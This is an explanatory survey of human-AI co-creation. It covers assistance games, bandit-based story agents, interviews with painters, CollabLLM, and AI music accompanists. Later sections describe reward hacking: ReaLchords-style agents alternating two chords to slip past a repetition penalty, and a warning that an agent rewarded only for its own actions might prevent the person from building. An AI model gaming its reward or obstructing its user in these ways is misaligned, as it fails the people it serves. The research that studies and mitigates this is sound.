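How well the rule works depends on the values in the table, which Horvitz meant to be values for the user. An agent trained on a different reward could follow the same rule and behave differently. Suppose an unwanted chord is worth 0.6 to the accompanist instead of 0, because the songwriter often lets such chords through. Acting is now worth 0.6 + 0.4p, and all three options are equal at p = 1/3. Above that point acting is best, so the agent never asks. The agent would now seem rude to the songwriter, even though its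 estimate of what she wants is as accurate as before.

LookOut had to guess only whether its user wanted one particular service. The rule doesn't address the much larger problem of inferring what someone wants from a song, and it leaves most of the division of control unspecified. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) credit this early work with showing how to allow for uncertainty about the user, but object that it did not specify the controls through which a person and a system would share the work.

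### Learning the division from feedback

A person may not be able to tell an agent how she wants to share the work, especially if she hasn't used it before. Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Following*, built a story-writing agent that tries to learn this during the session. It treats the choice of what to do next as a multi-armed bandit, the mathematical problem of a gambler choosing among several slot machines. Its three "arms" are rewriting the first half of the story, rewriting the second half, and writing a short review with one point of praise, one criticism and one suggestion.

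The story has four text boxes, for the beginning, development, climax and conclusion, with 20 to 30 words in each. The person writes first. The program gives her five points for every new character she types and 100 whenever she changes something and moves to another box. If she has at least 200 points when she leaves a box, the agent locks the boxes and takes its turn. A progress bar shows her points, and she can press a button to bring the agent in early.

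The agent picks one of the three tasks and carries it out with the language model Llama 2. It then asks the writer two questions, one about how they just worked together and one about the content. The writer answers each with "good" (1) or "bad" (0). The reward is 80% of the first answer plus 20% of the second. Lin and colleagues chose these weights because they wanted the agent to learn who should do what, rather than which sentences the writer liked. If the writer rejects the new text, the program restores the old version, but the language model doesn't learn from the rejection.

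The agent chooses tasks by Thompson sampling. It represents its belief about each task's average reward, which lies between 0 and 1, as a beta distribution, a curve that is higher over more likely averages. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. Both start at 1, which makes every average equally likely. On each turn the agent draws a random number from each of the three tasks' curves and does the task with the highest draw, so at first each task has a one in three chance of being chosen.

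Suppose the agent rewrites the second half, and the writer is glad it took on that task but dislikes the result. The reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The agent adds the reward to α and 1 minus the reward to β, so for this task α becomes 1.8 and β becomes 1.2. The expected reward, α/(α + β), rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The other two curves don't change, and the chance of the agent working on the second half next time rises from 33% to 42%. If the writer had liked the result but resented the agent for writing it, the reward would have been 0.2 and the chance would have fallen to 22%.

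Because Thompson sampling uses random draws, the agent keeps trying tasks whose value is still uncertain. Lin and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated writer who liked one task out of three and gave accurate feedback between 60% and 100% of the time. One simpler method picked a task at random one time in five and otherwise repeated the best task so far. Over ten turns, it did worse than picking at random every time. Another method, UCB1, favours tasks that it has rarely tried, and it did about as well as Thompson sampling. But UCB1 has no random element, and the researchers worried that it could get stuck on a poor choice.

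They then tested the agent on 39 people in the United States, most of whom considered themselves good at writing stories. Everyone used two versions for ten turns each, one that learned and one that chose its tasks at random, with the order balanced across participants. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the beginning and development and leave the rest to the AI as far as possible, but they didn't tell the AI about this instruction.

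| Question | Learning version | Random version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to collaborate with you | 69% | 51% |
| Capable and easy to work with | 62% | 56% |
| Led to a good story | 72% | 69% |
| Would recommend more | 43.6% | 20.5% |

People could choose both versions or neither for the first three questions, and 35.9% had no preference about which to recommend. Lin and colleagues report statistically significant differences in learning (p < 0.018) and recommendation (p < 0.001), but not in ease or story quality.

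The evidence for a preference is weaker than that second figure suggests. Of the 39 people, 17 would recommend the learning version, 8 would recommend the random one, and 14 had no preference. By a standard sign test, the probability that 25 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 8 is about 0.11. The published figures appear to have been calculated by treating the random version's percentage as exact, although it came from the same people and is just as uncertain.

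About half of the participants also thought that the random version had learned from them. One participant believed a version had learned because it built on the story they had typed, which any competent language model would do. The learning version asked for feedback after every turn, while the random version offered only to undo the change, so the questions alone may have made some people think the learning version was learning. The study measured what people believed about the agent, which doesn't show how often it actually chose the second half. One participant had the opposite of the intended experience, complaining that the learning version "almost refused" to work on the later sections while the random one had more interesting suggestions.

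The preference the agent had to learn was also assigned. Later research suggests that people may not usually have a single preferred division of control for an agent to learn. The co-writers in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) felt in control at different points in the process. Some wanted to decide when and how the AI generated text, while others cared more about their own writing process, especially being able to edit afterwards. The bandit would have only partly satisfied the first group. A writer can press the button to bring its turn forward, but she can't choose which task it does or stop it from stepping in once she has made enough edits. Her feedback teaches the agent what to do on its turn, but not when to take one.

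Preferences can also reverse. *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (2026) follows two musicians, Charles and Yichen, performing together, each with a responsive AI instrument. At first, Yichen felt in control when the instrument's output was changing, and Charles felt in control when it was stable. By their fifth performance, Yichen associated control with stability and thought that Charles was trying to push the music forward. Two people's reflections on their own performances are a small sample, but they show that a reversal can happen. Thompson sampling in the form that Lin and colleagues used would adapt slowly to one because it never discounts old feedback. After eight turns of full approval for one task, it would take eight turns of full disapproval to bring the expected reward back to 0.5.

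### Which stages painters keep for themselves

Working on a 100-word story for ten turns is very different from doing paid work for years. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, although 14 took part in the last round. Eleven of the original 17 worked professionally for game studios, publishers and design firms.

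In 2022, many of the artists rejected AI images as soulless or worthless collages. Over the next two years, several began to use AI for particular tasks, such as finding references, choosing colour schemes, painting backgrounds and making rough drafts to show clients. They still selected and corrected the results themselves, and kept their signature style and responsibility for the finished picture.

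By 2025, some artists had firm rules about which stages they did themselves. One hobbyist, who used to get stuck on colouring, always drew the sketch by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, corrected whatever looked wrong, and painted the final details. A professional used AI for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layouts, but never for a character's face. If AI designed the face, she said, "I'm just approving someone else's work instead of drawing."

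In Issak and colleagues' terms, a painter who approves a face made by an AI has full authority over it. She could reject it or ask for another, but she would still feel that she had lost something. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) gives a reason to take that feeling seriously. It argues that being able to veto an output, change a prompt or press "regenerate" isn't enough to show that a person has kept substantive control. This painter protected her autonomy over the part of the picture that mattered most to her.

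The painters didn't agree on which part that was. The hobbyist never handed the sketch to AI, but one of the professionals had AI make rough sketches from a general idea and used them to talk to clients. Two people in the 2025 interviews planned to use AI only for early ideas, so that their finished work wouldn't look like AI art. Any single division of labour built into a program would have hindered at least one of them.

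The painters' reasons are harder to establish than their routines. An earlier report on the same interviews, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), also quotes the hobbyist on the four steps, but in different words. There, the hobbyist says the steps guarantee the quality of the drawing and make the work feel meaningful, while in the later version they are the only way to feel that the drawing "is still mine". Both quotations are translated from Mandarin. They agree about who does what, but differ in how well they support the idea that people reserve stages to keep ownership. The evidence is also limited to what painters said about their work, since nobody watched them paint.

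Some of the painters had little say in how control was divided. One had felt cornered in 2022 by colleagues who kept posting AI drafts in the group chat, and by 2024 saw "no choice" but to accept the technology. Another could produce three or four concept drawings a day, when one a week had once been considered fast, but earned about the same and had to make more revisions. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported lower salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One design student, who had dismissed AI images as gibberish three years earlier, considered composition, colour, line and character design and found none that clearly still belonged to humans.

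Meng and colleagues suggest that drawing software should let artists mark a layer, such as the face, as human-only and change the marking later. Songwriting software could do the same for a melody or a lyric. This lock would stop the agent from changing that part, but it wouldn't help a painter whose client expects the picture the same afternoon.

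## How can an agent help with a goal it cannot see?

A songwriter can lock her melody so that an AI accompanist can't change it, but the agent still has to work out what she wants from the accompaniment. That would be hard even if the two had no conflict over harmony. An agent whose reward rose exactly when the song improved by her standards would have every incentive to help, but it still wouldn't know what those standards were.

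An assistance game models this case. The person and the agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Their interests are fully aligned, so any trouble must come from the agent's ignorance, poor coordination or the difficulty of the task.

### Why watching and asking pay

The idea came from research on software assistants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal, estimates what the goal is, and chooses the help that most reduces the total effort of reaching it. The assistant substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like tasks and in finding folders on a computer. The model treated the person as part of the assistant's environment, so it couldn't explain why she might change her behaviour to help the assistant understand her.

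Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from someone's behaviour, usually on the assumption that she acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, both players know that one of them is trying to learn. The game has these parts:

- The state, s, is the work so far, such as half a verse.
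- At each step, the person takes an action aᴴ and the agent takes an action aᴿ. Together these determine, perhaps with some chance, the next state.
- The reward parameters, θ, describe what the person wants. Only she observes them, but both players know how likely each possible θ was at the start.
- The reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), is a number that both players receive at each step.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

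The person's policy, πᴴ, can depend on θ. The agent's policy, πᴿ, can depend only on what it has seen. The value of a pair of policies over T steps is their joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ], summed from t = 1 to T

E is the average over everything uncertain, including θ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the sum. Both players maximize the same expected sum, so there is always a best pair of policies, though several may be equally good.

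Watching or asking can help the agent raise J, even though the formula doesn't directly reward either. Suppose ten bars of the verse remain. The pair score 1 for each bar of accompaniment that suits the songwriter and −1 for each bar that doesn't. She wants either strange harmony throughout or familiar harmony throughout, and the agent considers them equally likely. If it guesses and she has no chance to correct it, the expected total is 0. If it stays silent for one bar and her singing reveals the answer, the total is 9. Asking a question that took up one bar would give the same total. If the agent gives its best guess a probability p of being right, the expected total from guessing is 10(2p − 1), so it should start playing at once only if p is above 0.95.

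The person also has a reason to teach the agent. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. The robot would then learn only that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on what she makes herself but gains 4.1 on what the robot makes. Similarly, a songwriter might sing an exaggerated version of the style she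 wants so that it is clear to the agent, even though the take would be poor.

In this example, teaching is worthwhile only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the pair's total only from 69 to about 69.3, because ordinary behaviour is informative enough when preferences are strong. Teaching helped more consistently in a simulated navigation task. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to inform the robot gave it a better estimate of the reward than efficient ones did. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else.

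### Finding the best policies

A best pair of policies is of little use if nobody can compute it. In a longer 2014 article with the same title as their first, Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution.

The problem is easier when people accept help that is useful and can easily ignore help that isn't. Fern and Tadepalli show in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that a simple agent that doesn't plan ahead then loses little compared with one that knows the goal. The loss is at most the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the goal, a measure of uncertainty that grows by only a fixed amount each time the number of equally likely goals doubles. An accompanist fits this case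 imperfectly, because the songwriter can delete an unwanted chord but may already have lost her place in the take.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person already knows the reward to find the best policies with exponentially less computation. Their method also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. For pairs who learn over many rounds, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave efficient methods that bring the pair's average reward up to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have earned. They also proved that guaranteeing a higher fraction is computationally intractable, so even a pair with no conflict may have to accept less than the best joint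 policies would earn.

### Building a house from someone else's blueprint

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an agent build a house together, but only the person can see the blueprint. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They can't talk, so the agent has to learn about the house by watching the person and seeing which of its own blocks they remove.

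The reward depends on the edit distance, d, between the current structure and the blueprint, which is the smallest number of blocks anyone would need to place or break to finish the house. At each step the pair's reward is the fall in this distance:

reward = d(before) − d(after)

A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1, whoever takes it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the agent learned to do almost nothing. If an untrained agent places blocks at random and is right one time in ten, each block is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. Building would become worthwhile if the agent learned to predict the house, but the rewards make this hard to learn. They include points for the person's blocks as well as the agent's, sometimes penalize a sensible guess, and accumulate over as many as 1,500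 steps. Early in training, the agent most easily learns that building loses points, and once it stops building, it gets no further evidence about which blocks would have been right.

The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the agent only for its own actions and giving it extra training in placing correct blocks. They warned that the first change could be dangerous, because an agent that gets no reward for the person's work may gain by preventing the person from doing it.

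Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through continuations. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move because it has the rules of the game. The agent in the building task can't do this, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a blueprint the agent can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with a memory of the session to predict four things: the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, the person's next action, which of the agent's actions look promising, and the total reward still to come.

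Before each action during training, the agent runs a tree search, which repeats these steps many times:

1. It picks one of its own actions to consider, choosing the action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Q(a) is the average result of that action in the search so far, and P(a) is the network's initial preference for it. N is the number of actions the search has tried from this point, n(a) is how many of those were a, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.
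2. It draws an action for the person at random, using the network's predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting structure and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. If the network gives an 80% chance that a position should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation that it hasn't searched before. The network estimates the reward still to come from there, and the search uses the total to update its averages for the earlier actions.

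The agent then favours the action that the search tried most often. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the real blueprint, the person's moves and the rewards, and its preferences move closer to the search's choices. The agent can thus learn about houses from every session, even those where it builds nothing.

Step 3 also explains why the agent is cautious. A block is worth placing for its immediate reward only when the agent is more than 50% sure it belongs there. While the agent is less sure than that about the walls, it can still help by digging the foundation, which requires very little knowledge of the design.

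Laidlaw and colleagues tested the agents on 1,000 sessions with houses they had kept out of training. A program that imitated human players played the person's role.

| Partner | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

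With AssistanceZero, the simulated player finished more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The agent did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the test. Memory was essential. In a separate comparison, removing it cut the share built by the agent from 25.2% to −0.6%, so the agent did slightly more harm than good.

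Sixteen real players provided a better test. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a second AI assistant and with an experienced human player. The second assistant had learned much as chatbots do, first to predict builders' moves and then to imitate a human helper. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the second assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the rest.

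The study is small, and the imitator was at a disadvantage because the researchers had recorded only nine sessions of a human helping someone build. The result still shows that an agent can infer a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour well enough for people to notice the help. However, the case was favourable because every participant had the finished house displayed in front of them.

### Searching for a sound without a target

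Sound designers often start without an equivalent of the blueprint. Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, built an agent called Co-Explorer to help designers search a synthesizer's settings. The synthesizer had ten controls with about 100 levels each, giving some 10²⁰ combinations. When the agent explores by itself, it moves one control by one step ten times a second, and the user hears the sound change.

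The user can press one key to encourage the agent's current direction and another to discourage it. She can also mark the present sound as part of a good or bad zone, send the agent back to an earlier sound, make it jump somewhere new, or turn the knobs herself. The agent starts each session with no knowledge of her taste, and she can erase what it has learned at any time.

A neural network predicts what feedback each possible step would receive, and the agent usually takes the step with the highest prediction. Because people take a moment to react, the agent spreads the credit for each key press over the last several steps. It also receives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar settings, equal to √(1/(V + 0.01)), where V estimates the number of its visits to that setting. The bonus is 10 for a setting it has never visited, about 1 after one visit and about 0.1 after a hundred, while a key press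 counts as 1 or −1.

AssistanceZero plans for the total reward over a session, but Co-Explorer aims only for approval of its next step. Scurto and colleagues chose this approach after watching four sound designers use an earlier version with a standard learning algorithm. That algorithm works best when people's feedback is consistent, but the designers' feedback was not. One pressed the negative button to "change sound", and another sometimes pressed a button just to see what the agent would do. The designers complained that the agent kept going in directions they had rejected.

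Twelve professionals then tried Co-Explorer in a workshop. In the first task, they chose five sounds that represented what the synthesizer could do, and they let the agent explore by itself for about 13 of the 25 minutes. They gave between 54 and 1,489 pieces of feedback on its direction. In the second task, they made sounds to match the atmosphere of four pictures. Some collected sounds they liked and then made variations on them, using the agent only for short stretches. Others let it explore for long periods and listened for something that suited a picture. Three participants had wanted the agent to respond faster in the first task, and participants generally found it easier to work with in the second, which was more open-ended.

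In a separate experiment, 14 people alternated between Co-Explorer and ordinary knobs. They rated Co-Explorer significantly higher on a group of qualities that included being inventive and exciting, and the knobs significantly higher on being clear, supportive and efficient. Scurto and colleagues concluded that guiding the agent supports creativity better than the knobs do. The ratings show that people found the process more stimulating, but nobody judged whether the sounds were better. Progress also could not be measured as a percentage, as it was for the house, because there was no target.

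### Rewarding a reply for what comes after it

A writer who asks a language model for help may also have only a rough idea of what she wants. Developers usually train these models on people's ratings of single replies, which does little to reward asking a question first. A complete draft looks more helpful than a question such as "What tone do you want?", even if the writer will spend the next half hour correcting the draft.

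Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. During training, the model produces a possible reply, and a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a couple of turns. This happens several times for each reply. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward for a reply = E[ score of the whole conversation, including what follows ]

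For document writing, the score is the sum of three parts. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the draft shares with a reference document. A length penalty reaches 0.2 for a conversation of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Another language model rates how interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

In one of their programming examples, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words and punctuation, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asks about the options first. A language model judging only the immediate reply scores the code higher. After two or three simulated turns, the question scores much higher because the answers lead to a correct program.

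Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way and compared it with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table shows the results for document writing with simulated users.

| Model | BLEU | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 46 |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 92 |

The average improvement of 18.5% over the best alternative covers documents, programming and mathematics together. For documents alone, BLEU improved by about 5%. The large gain in interactivity is less surprising because training had rewarded a similar rating. On a separate reading test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked more unnecessary questions, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original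 model.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 online workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three models. Among CollabLLM users, 57% rated their finished document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also spent about 10% less time on their documents. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A CollabLLM user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another disliked having to repeat information. The workers were rating documents they had helped write, so the figures are better evidence of satisfaction than of quality.

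Co-Explorer starts with no knowledge of a person's reactions and learns them while she works, as did the story-writing agent that Lin and colleagues tested. Co-Explorer loses what it has learned when she resets it. CollabLLM instead learns a general way of working with people before the session and isn't trained further during it. Its training is closer to an assistance game than it first appears. The real writers had no finished text in mind, but the simulated user in training had a complete article to consult. The model was rewarded more for drafts that resembled that article, so a good draft that took a different approach would have scored badly.

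### Where the assumptions strain

In an assistance game, θ is fixed before the first action and the person knows it throughout. She may struggle to communicate it, but she never discovers that she wants something else. The songwriter in the first example, however, had no preference for a minor chord until the agent played one. A participant in Scurto and colleagues' pilot study described exploring as a state in which "you do not aim at something precise". If an agent treated such a person's early choices as evidence of a settled goal, it could become confident about a goal that didn't exist. Goals that form during the work therefore need a different analysis.

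The model also assumes that the agent has the same reward as the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this a reasonable starting point for machines. They argued that, unlike a human employee, who has her own desires, an AI is misaligned only because of missing information, since we could program the correct reward if we could write it down. This holds only if the developers want to program the user's reward, and a company with its own interests may not. If the rewards differ, the songwriter has a reason to hide her taste, as in any mixed-motive game, and the agent can no longer treat her behaviour as an honest demonstration.

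The third assumption is that the agent has an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an agent should infer from a person's action depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. A songwriter's silence about a chord suggests approval if she usually objects to chords she dislikes, but not if she never interrupts anyone. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language models that decide when to ask questions, but its solution is also optimal only for the assumed model of the user.

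Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much this matters by training assistants with eight different models of a human builder. Two models chose nearly optimal actions and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these two were the worst at helping the other simulated builders. Models that only imitated recorded players built too little, completing at most 71% in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The most useful models combined imitation with planning, and the researchers used one of these to train the assistant for their study with real players.

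They could make these comparisons because they knew what each player was trying to build. With a song or an essay, it is much harder to tell whether a simulated person is realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that a simulated user is effectively the environment an assistant learns in, so anything unrealistic about the user can affect the assistant's behaviour. Some researchers vary the simulation to reduce this problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), for example, describes training with both patient and impatient users. This variety would help with a songwriter who dislikes questions, but less with one who presses a button just out of curiosity.

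An agent can also help without inferring a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. It chooses the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and each successive word had a probability of 0.9, it would write six words, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. An accompanist built this way could fill in the third repetition of a chorus and stop at the bridge, where the music is harder to predict. It would rarely waste the songwriter's time, but it would never have played the minor chord that made her rewrite her last line, because that chord was not predictable.

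## What happens when the agent is rewarded for a measurable substitute?

Developers can also produce an overly predictable accompanist by accident. If they reward the agent for how well its chords fit the melody, as a proxy for good music, it may earn a high reward without making good music. Researchers call this reward hacking. In live accompaniment, the agent may keep repeating the same few safe chords.

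### Why imitating finished songs isn't enough

Musicians who improvise together play at the same time, so an accompanist has to choose each chord before hearing the note it will accompany. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, trained an agent to do this in steps of a sixteenth note. If xₜ is the melody at step t and yₜ is the chord, the agent's policy gives each possible chord a probability based only on earlier steps:

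P(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The agent first learned by imitation, predicting the chords in a collection of 38,000 melodies with accompaniments. The earlier chords in these finished songs nearly always fit the melody, so the agent saw almost no examples of recovering from a wrong chord. In live play, it has to continue from its own chords, some of which are wrong, and one mistake tends to lead to another. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

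The imitation-only model did about as well as the researchers' later models when they gave it eight beats of correct chords to start with, but it never caught up when it had to start by itself. When they moved the melody up six semitones partway through, its harmony got worse and stayed worse.

Reinforcement learning gives the agent practice with its own mistakes. ReaLchords plays a whole accompaniment to a melody from the collection, then receives a reward based on how well the two go together. Two kinds of neural network calculate it. One converts the melody and the chords into separate lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The other takes both parts together and estimates the probability that they come from the same song. Both networks learned from real pairings and random mismatches, without human ratings. Training also penalizes the agent for departing from a "teacher"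 model that can see the whole melody in advance, which pushes the agent to anticipate what comes next.

With this training, the melody note belonged to the chord 48% of the time, compared with 37% for imitation alone and 71% in the real songs. ReaLchords recovered quickly from the change of key. It also learned to stay silent for the first few beats, as people often do with an unfamiliar player. Ten musicians who compared short clips preferred it to the imitation-only model.

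But its rhythm became more uniform. The entropy of the chord lengths, which is higher when the lengths are more varied, fell from 2.21 to 1.35, compared with 2.19 for the real songs. ReaLchords tended to hold each chord for two or four beats, and the researchers suspected that it was choosing "safer" progressions.

Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLJam*, built an interface for playing with these agents live that shows upcoming chords falling towards an on-screen keyboard. Six experienced musicians strongly preferred the agents trained by reinforcement learning to the imitation-only one. They rated their enjoyment at 4.3 out of 5, but their sense of control at only 2.7. Some complained that the agent ignored the structure of a song. They also thought the agent adapted better when it always played its most probable chord, yet five of the six chose the more varied setting for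 their final performance. They had started with that setting, so their choice is only weak evidence that they would accept less adaptation in exchange for variety.

### How a reward for fit leads to two chords

Suppose the songwriter is singing in C major and the agent can't predict her next note. A C major chord would contain the note 50% of the time, and F major and G major chords would each contain it 40% of the time. An agent that rotates through all three chords will fit her melody 43% of the time, while one that plays only C major will fit it 50% of the time but soon bore her.

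Real melodies contain more clues than this, and the ReaLchords reward is more sophisticated than a count of matching notes, but the pressure to narrow the output is similar. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes such narrowing to maximizing average reward.

A policy's average score is highest when it always produces the top-scoring output, even if others score nearly as well. A penalty for drifting from an earlier model can oppose this pressure, as the same 2026 paper explains, but doesn't remove it.

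Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, found the problem in their version of ReaLchords. A musician who played with it complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Their training rules already penalized playing one chord more than four times in a row, but an agent can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords.

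### Adding a reward for realism

Their remedy, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), adds a second neural network called a discriminator. It learns to distinguish the agent's chord sequences from those in real songs, and the agent earns more when the discriminator mistakes its chords for real ones. Training maximizes the average value of:

fit + rules + realism − β × drift + γ × entropy

- Fit comes from the two kinds of network that ReaLchords used, plus versions that consider only rhythm.
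- Rules subtract points for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord too often.
- Realism is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the chords come from a real song. A D of 0.1 earns 0.11, 0.5 earns 0.69 and 0.9 earns 2.30.
- Drift is the average of log π(y|x) − log φ(y|x) over the agent's accompaniments. Here π is the agent's policy and φ is a reference model that sees the whole melody. β is 0.001.
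- Entropy rewards the agent for spreading its probability over more chords. γ is 0.01.

Each of the two main rewards blocks a shortcut that the other allows. Two alternating chords may fit the melody well, but the discriminator can easily distinguish them from the chords of a real song. A progression copied from a real song would look realistic, but it would get little reward for fit if it didn't match what the songwriter was singing.

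The discriminator receives only the chords. When it also received the melody, the agent's playing became less varied, perhaps because the discriminator had memorized particular pairings. Doubling the weight on realism made the chords fit less well, and removing the rules led the agent to produce sequences that weren't valid chords. The discriminator therefore didn't fully prevent reward hacking.

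The discriminator also mustn't learn too fast, because if it gave every accompaniment a D near 0, the reward wouldn't show which changes were improvements. For the first 200 of 1,000 training rounds, the discriminator updates once every five rounds. After that, it updates only if the agent's average realism reward over the last three rounds is above 1.0 (a D of about 0.63). It made only 27 updates in the last 800 rounds.

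The drift penalty alone is too weak to keep the agent's outputs varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when no other term encourages variety, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to φ × exp(reward/β), where φ is the output's probability under the reference model and β is the weight on the drift penalty. Suppose two accompaniments are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.01. With β at 0.001, the best policy would play the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often.

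### Three tests of the remedy

The researchers measured how well the melody and chords fit together by the note-in-chord ratio, the fraction of the melody's sounding time spent on notes in the current chord. Over a C major chord, for example, a C counts toward the ratio but a D doesn't. Real songs score well below 100% because their melodies often pass through notes outside the chord.

They measured variety by the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct accompaniments a collection effectively contains. A network first represents each of n accompaniments as a list of numbers. The researchers then make an n × n table of the similarities between them and divide it by n. If the table's eigenvalues (numbers that summarize its structure) are λ₁ to λₙ, the score is:

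Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 for four identical accompaniments, 4 for four completely dissimilar ones, and 2 for two copies each of two dissimilar ones. The table below gives the note-in-chord ratio first and the Vendi score second. Vendi scores are comparable only within a column, because each test used different music.

| System | Fixed melodies | Learned melody partner | Musicians |
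|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.8%, 29.5 | 65.0%, 18.1 | 44.8%, 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 48.4%, 21.0 | 62.6%, 7.5 | 46.2%, 9.8 |
| GAPT without realism reward | 47.6%, 20.8 | 54.0%, 5.7 | – |
| GAPT | 49.7%, 26.6 | 64.8%, 12.9 | 46.7%, 11.8 |
| Real songs | 72.7%, 27.9 | – | – |

In the first test, the agents accompanied recorded melodies they hadn't trained on. The realism reward brought variety most of the way back to the level of real songs without reducing fit. The version without it still had the drift penalty and the entropy bonus, so those weren't enough to restore variety. Variety also increased when the researchers repeated training from different random starting points and with another reinforcement learning algorithm. The imitation-only model had the most variety, but its chords often clashed with the melody.

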